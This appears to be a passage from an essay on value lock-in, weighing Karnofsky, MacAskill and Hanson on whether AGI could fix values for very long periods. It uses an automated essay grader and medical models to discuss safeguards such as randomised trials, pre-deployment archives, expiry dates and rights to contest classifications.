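Preserving the text would not be enough to prevent change, because rulers also die, rebels overthrow them and disasters weaken them. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, argues that advanced technology could remove most of these causes of change. Digital minds need not age, and a government that controlled the computers they ran on could watch everything they did. He thinks competition between societies is the cause most likely to remain. That competition could also end if one power got far enough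 ahead, or if rivals agreed to divide up territory and never attack each other.

The economist Robin Hanson objects to this kind of argument in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a response to an earlier book by MacAskill. Hanson points out that living forever does not keep values stable. Cities, nations and companies can outlive all their members, yet their values often change. Software often changes too, even though people can copy it perfectly. He also doubts that one power would take over, and expects competition to continue. He argues that a central authority strong enough to prevent lock-in by limiting competition might itself cause lock-in.

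Checking each new version against a stored original partly answers the first objection, because no city or nation has ever been able to do that. It would work only if developers could give an AGI exactly the goals they intended and nobody with the power to change those goals wanted to. MacAskill also replies that constant change in the past doesn't prove that change will continue, since a roulette ball moves unpredictably but still settles. Neither he nor Karnofsky is confident that lock-in will happen, and Karnofsky calls his own discussion of it underdeveloped. The argument supports the claim that very long preservation is possible better than it supports any estimate of how likely it is.

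### A goal that somebody fixed and a scheme that nobody chose

In MacAskill's example, somebody chooses the goal, writes it down and defends it, so opponents know what to oppose. The essay grader's standard for good writing can last without anyone choosing to make it permanent, because students and teachers keep agreeing with it and the data keep matching it. In Qiu and colleagues' model of lock-in, the wrong answer also spreads without anyone planning it.

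A scheme of this kind is harder to notice but also less secure. No machine restores it when people drift away from it, and a new fashion in writing might end it. Arguments that AGI could preserve a chosen goal for millions of years therefore give no reason to expect such a scheme to last nearly as long.

Suppose a government wrote a permanent constitution that promised every child a good education, at a time when everybody took this to mean high scores from the grader. An AGI that faithfully enforced the constitution would preserve that meaning, including omissions that nobody had chosen. If a later generation complained, officials could reload the original AGI to settle the dispute, and it would confirm the old interpretation. People who wanted to lock in a goal for a very long time would therefore need to check its categories for mistakes first.

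### Keeping correction possible

Leaving some places without the system gives the best evidence of what it does. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign some caregivers to use a model and others to work without it, then compare their patients' outcomes. In the invented hospital example, 120 of 200 patients would survive in places without the model, compared with 100 of 200 in places with it. Comparing results before and after deployment gives weaker evidence, because treatments and patients may change for other reasons.

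Researchers could mix essays from schools with and without the grader, remove the names, and ask teachers from both groups to judge them. Consistent disagreement between the two groups would be evidence that the grader had changed teachers' standards, though it would not show whose standards were better. The schools without the grader would have to stay independent for a long time, perhaps a generation, and their students would miss any benefits. Those schools could also pick up the grader's standards from shared textbooks or from teachers who change jobs.

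Keeping records from before deployment is cheaper. Kim recommends taking measurements before people encounter a system, and using evaluators who haven't seen its conclusions. A school authority could keep a large sample of old essays, with several readers' judgments and their reasons. It should keep the essays themselves, because scores preserve only the distinctions people thought to record. Hospitals should also keep records of which patients they treated before they had a model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, in their simple setting, this can help an analyst tell whether rising accuracy is a good or a bad sign. Such records become less relevant as medicine and writing change, and later readers may misunderstand the reasons in them.

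Using several models could draw attention to cases on which they disagree, but not to mistakes they share. A school authority would do better to commission automated graders from people with different ideas of good writing, and to train each on different teachers' judgments, than to buy several existing language models. It would then have to give up a single comparable score or decide how to combine scores that measure different things.

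An expiry date would make officials justify a scheme again before continuing to use it. It could also make switching easier, if schools knew the date in advance and avoided building everything around one grader. Revisions of the DSM worked a little like this, with mixed results. The 1968 revision kept homosexuality as a disorder under a new heading, and the 1987 revision removed what was left of the diagnosis. A deadline gives critics a chance to object, but reviewers who share the scheme's assumptions can renew it. Frequent reviews also cost money and make it harder to compare results over time.

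If people could contest the categories a system applies to them, they could supply evidence that its operators lack. Kim proposes that people should be able to refuse an inference about their mental state, delay its use, override it, or appeal against its consequences. Their corrections would have to change what the system does next, not just be collected as complaints. These rights could also help test whether a label appears accurate partly because people are pressured to accept it. This would be the case if people who could easily reject the label moved towards it less than people who couldn't.

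Most appeals challenge a single decision and leave the category in place. A Texas school can ask for a person to rescore an essay, but that person uses the same rubric. The activists of the 1970s challenged the diagnosis itself, which took years of protest because they had no formal way to do it. A formal procedure might have been quicker. Any such procedure would also have to deal with groups that object to an accurate category because it is inconvenient, and it would do little for people who don't know how a system has classified them.

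Someone would have to enforce these protections, and Hanson's warning about central power would apply to them. A national regulator that certified every grader, chose the archive of old essays and ran all the appeals could impose its own idea of good writing on every school. Letting each region choose its own arrangements would reduce that danger, but regions might still end up with the same categories if they all bought the cheapest grader.
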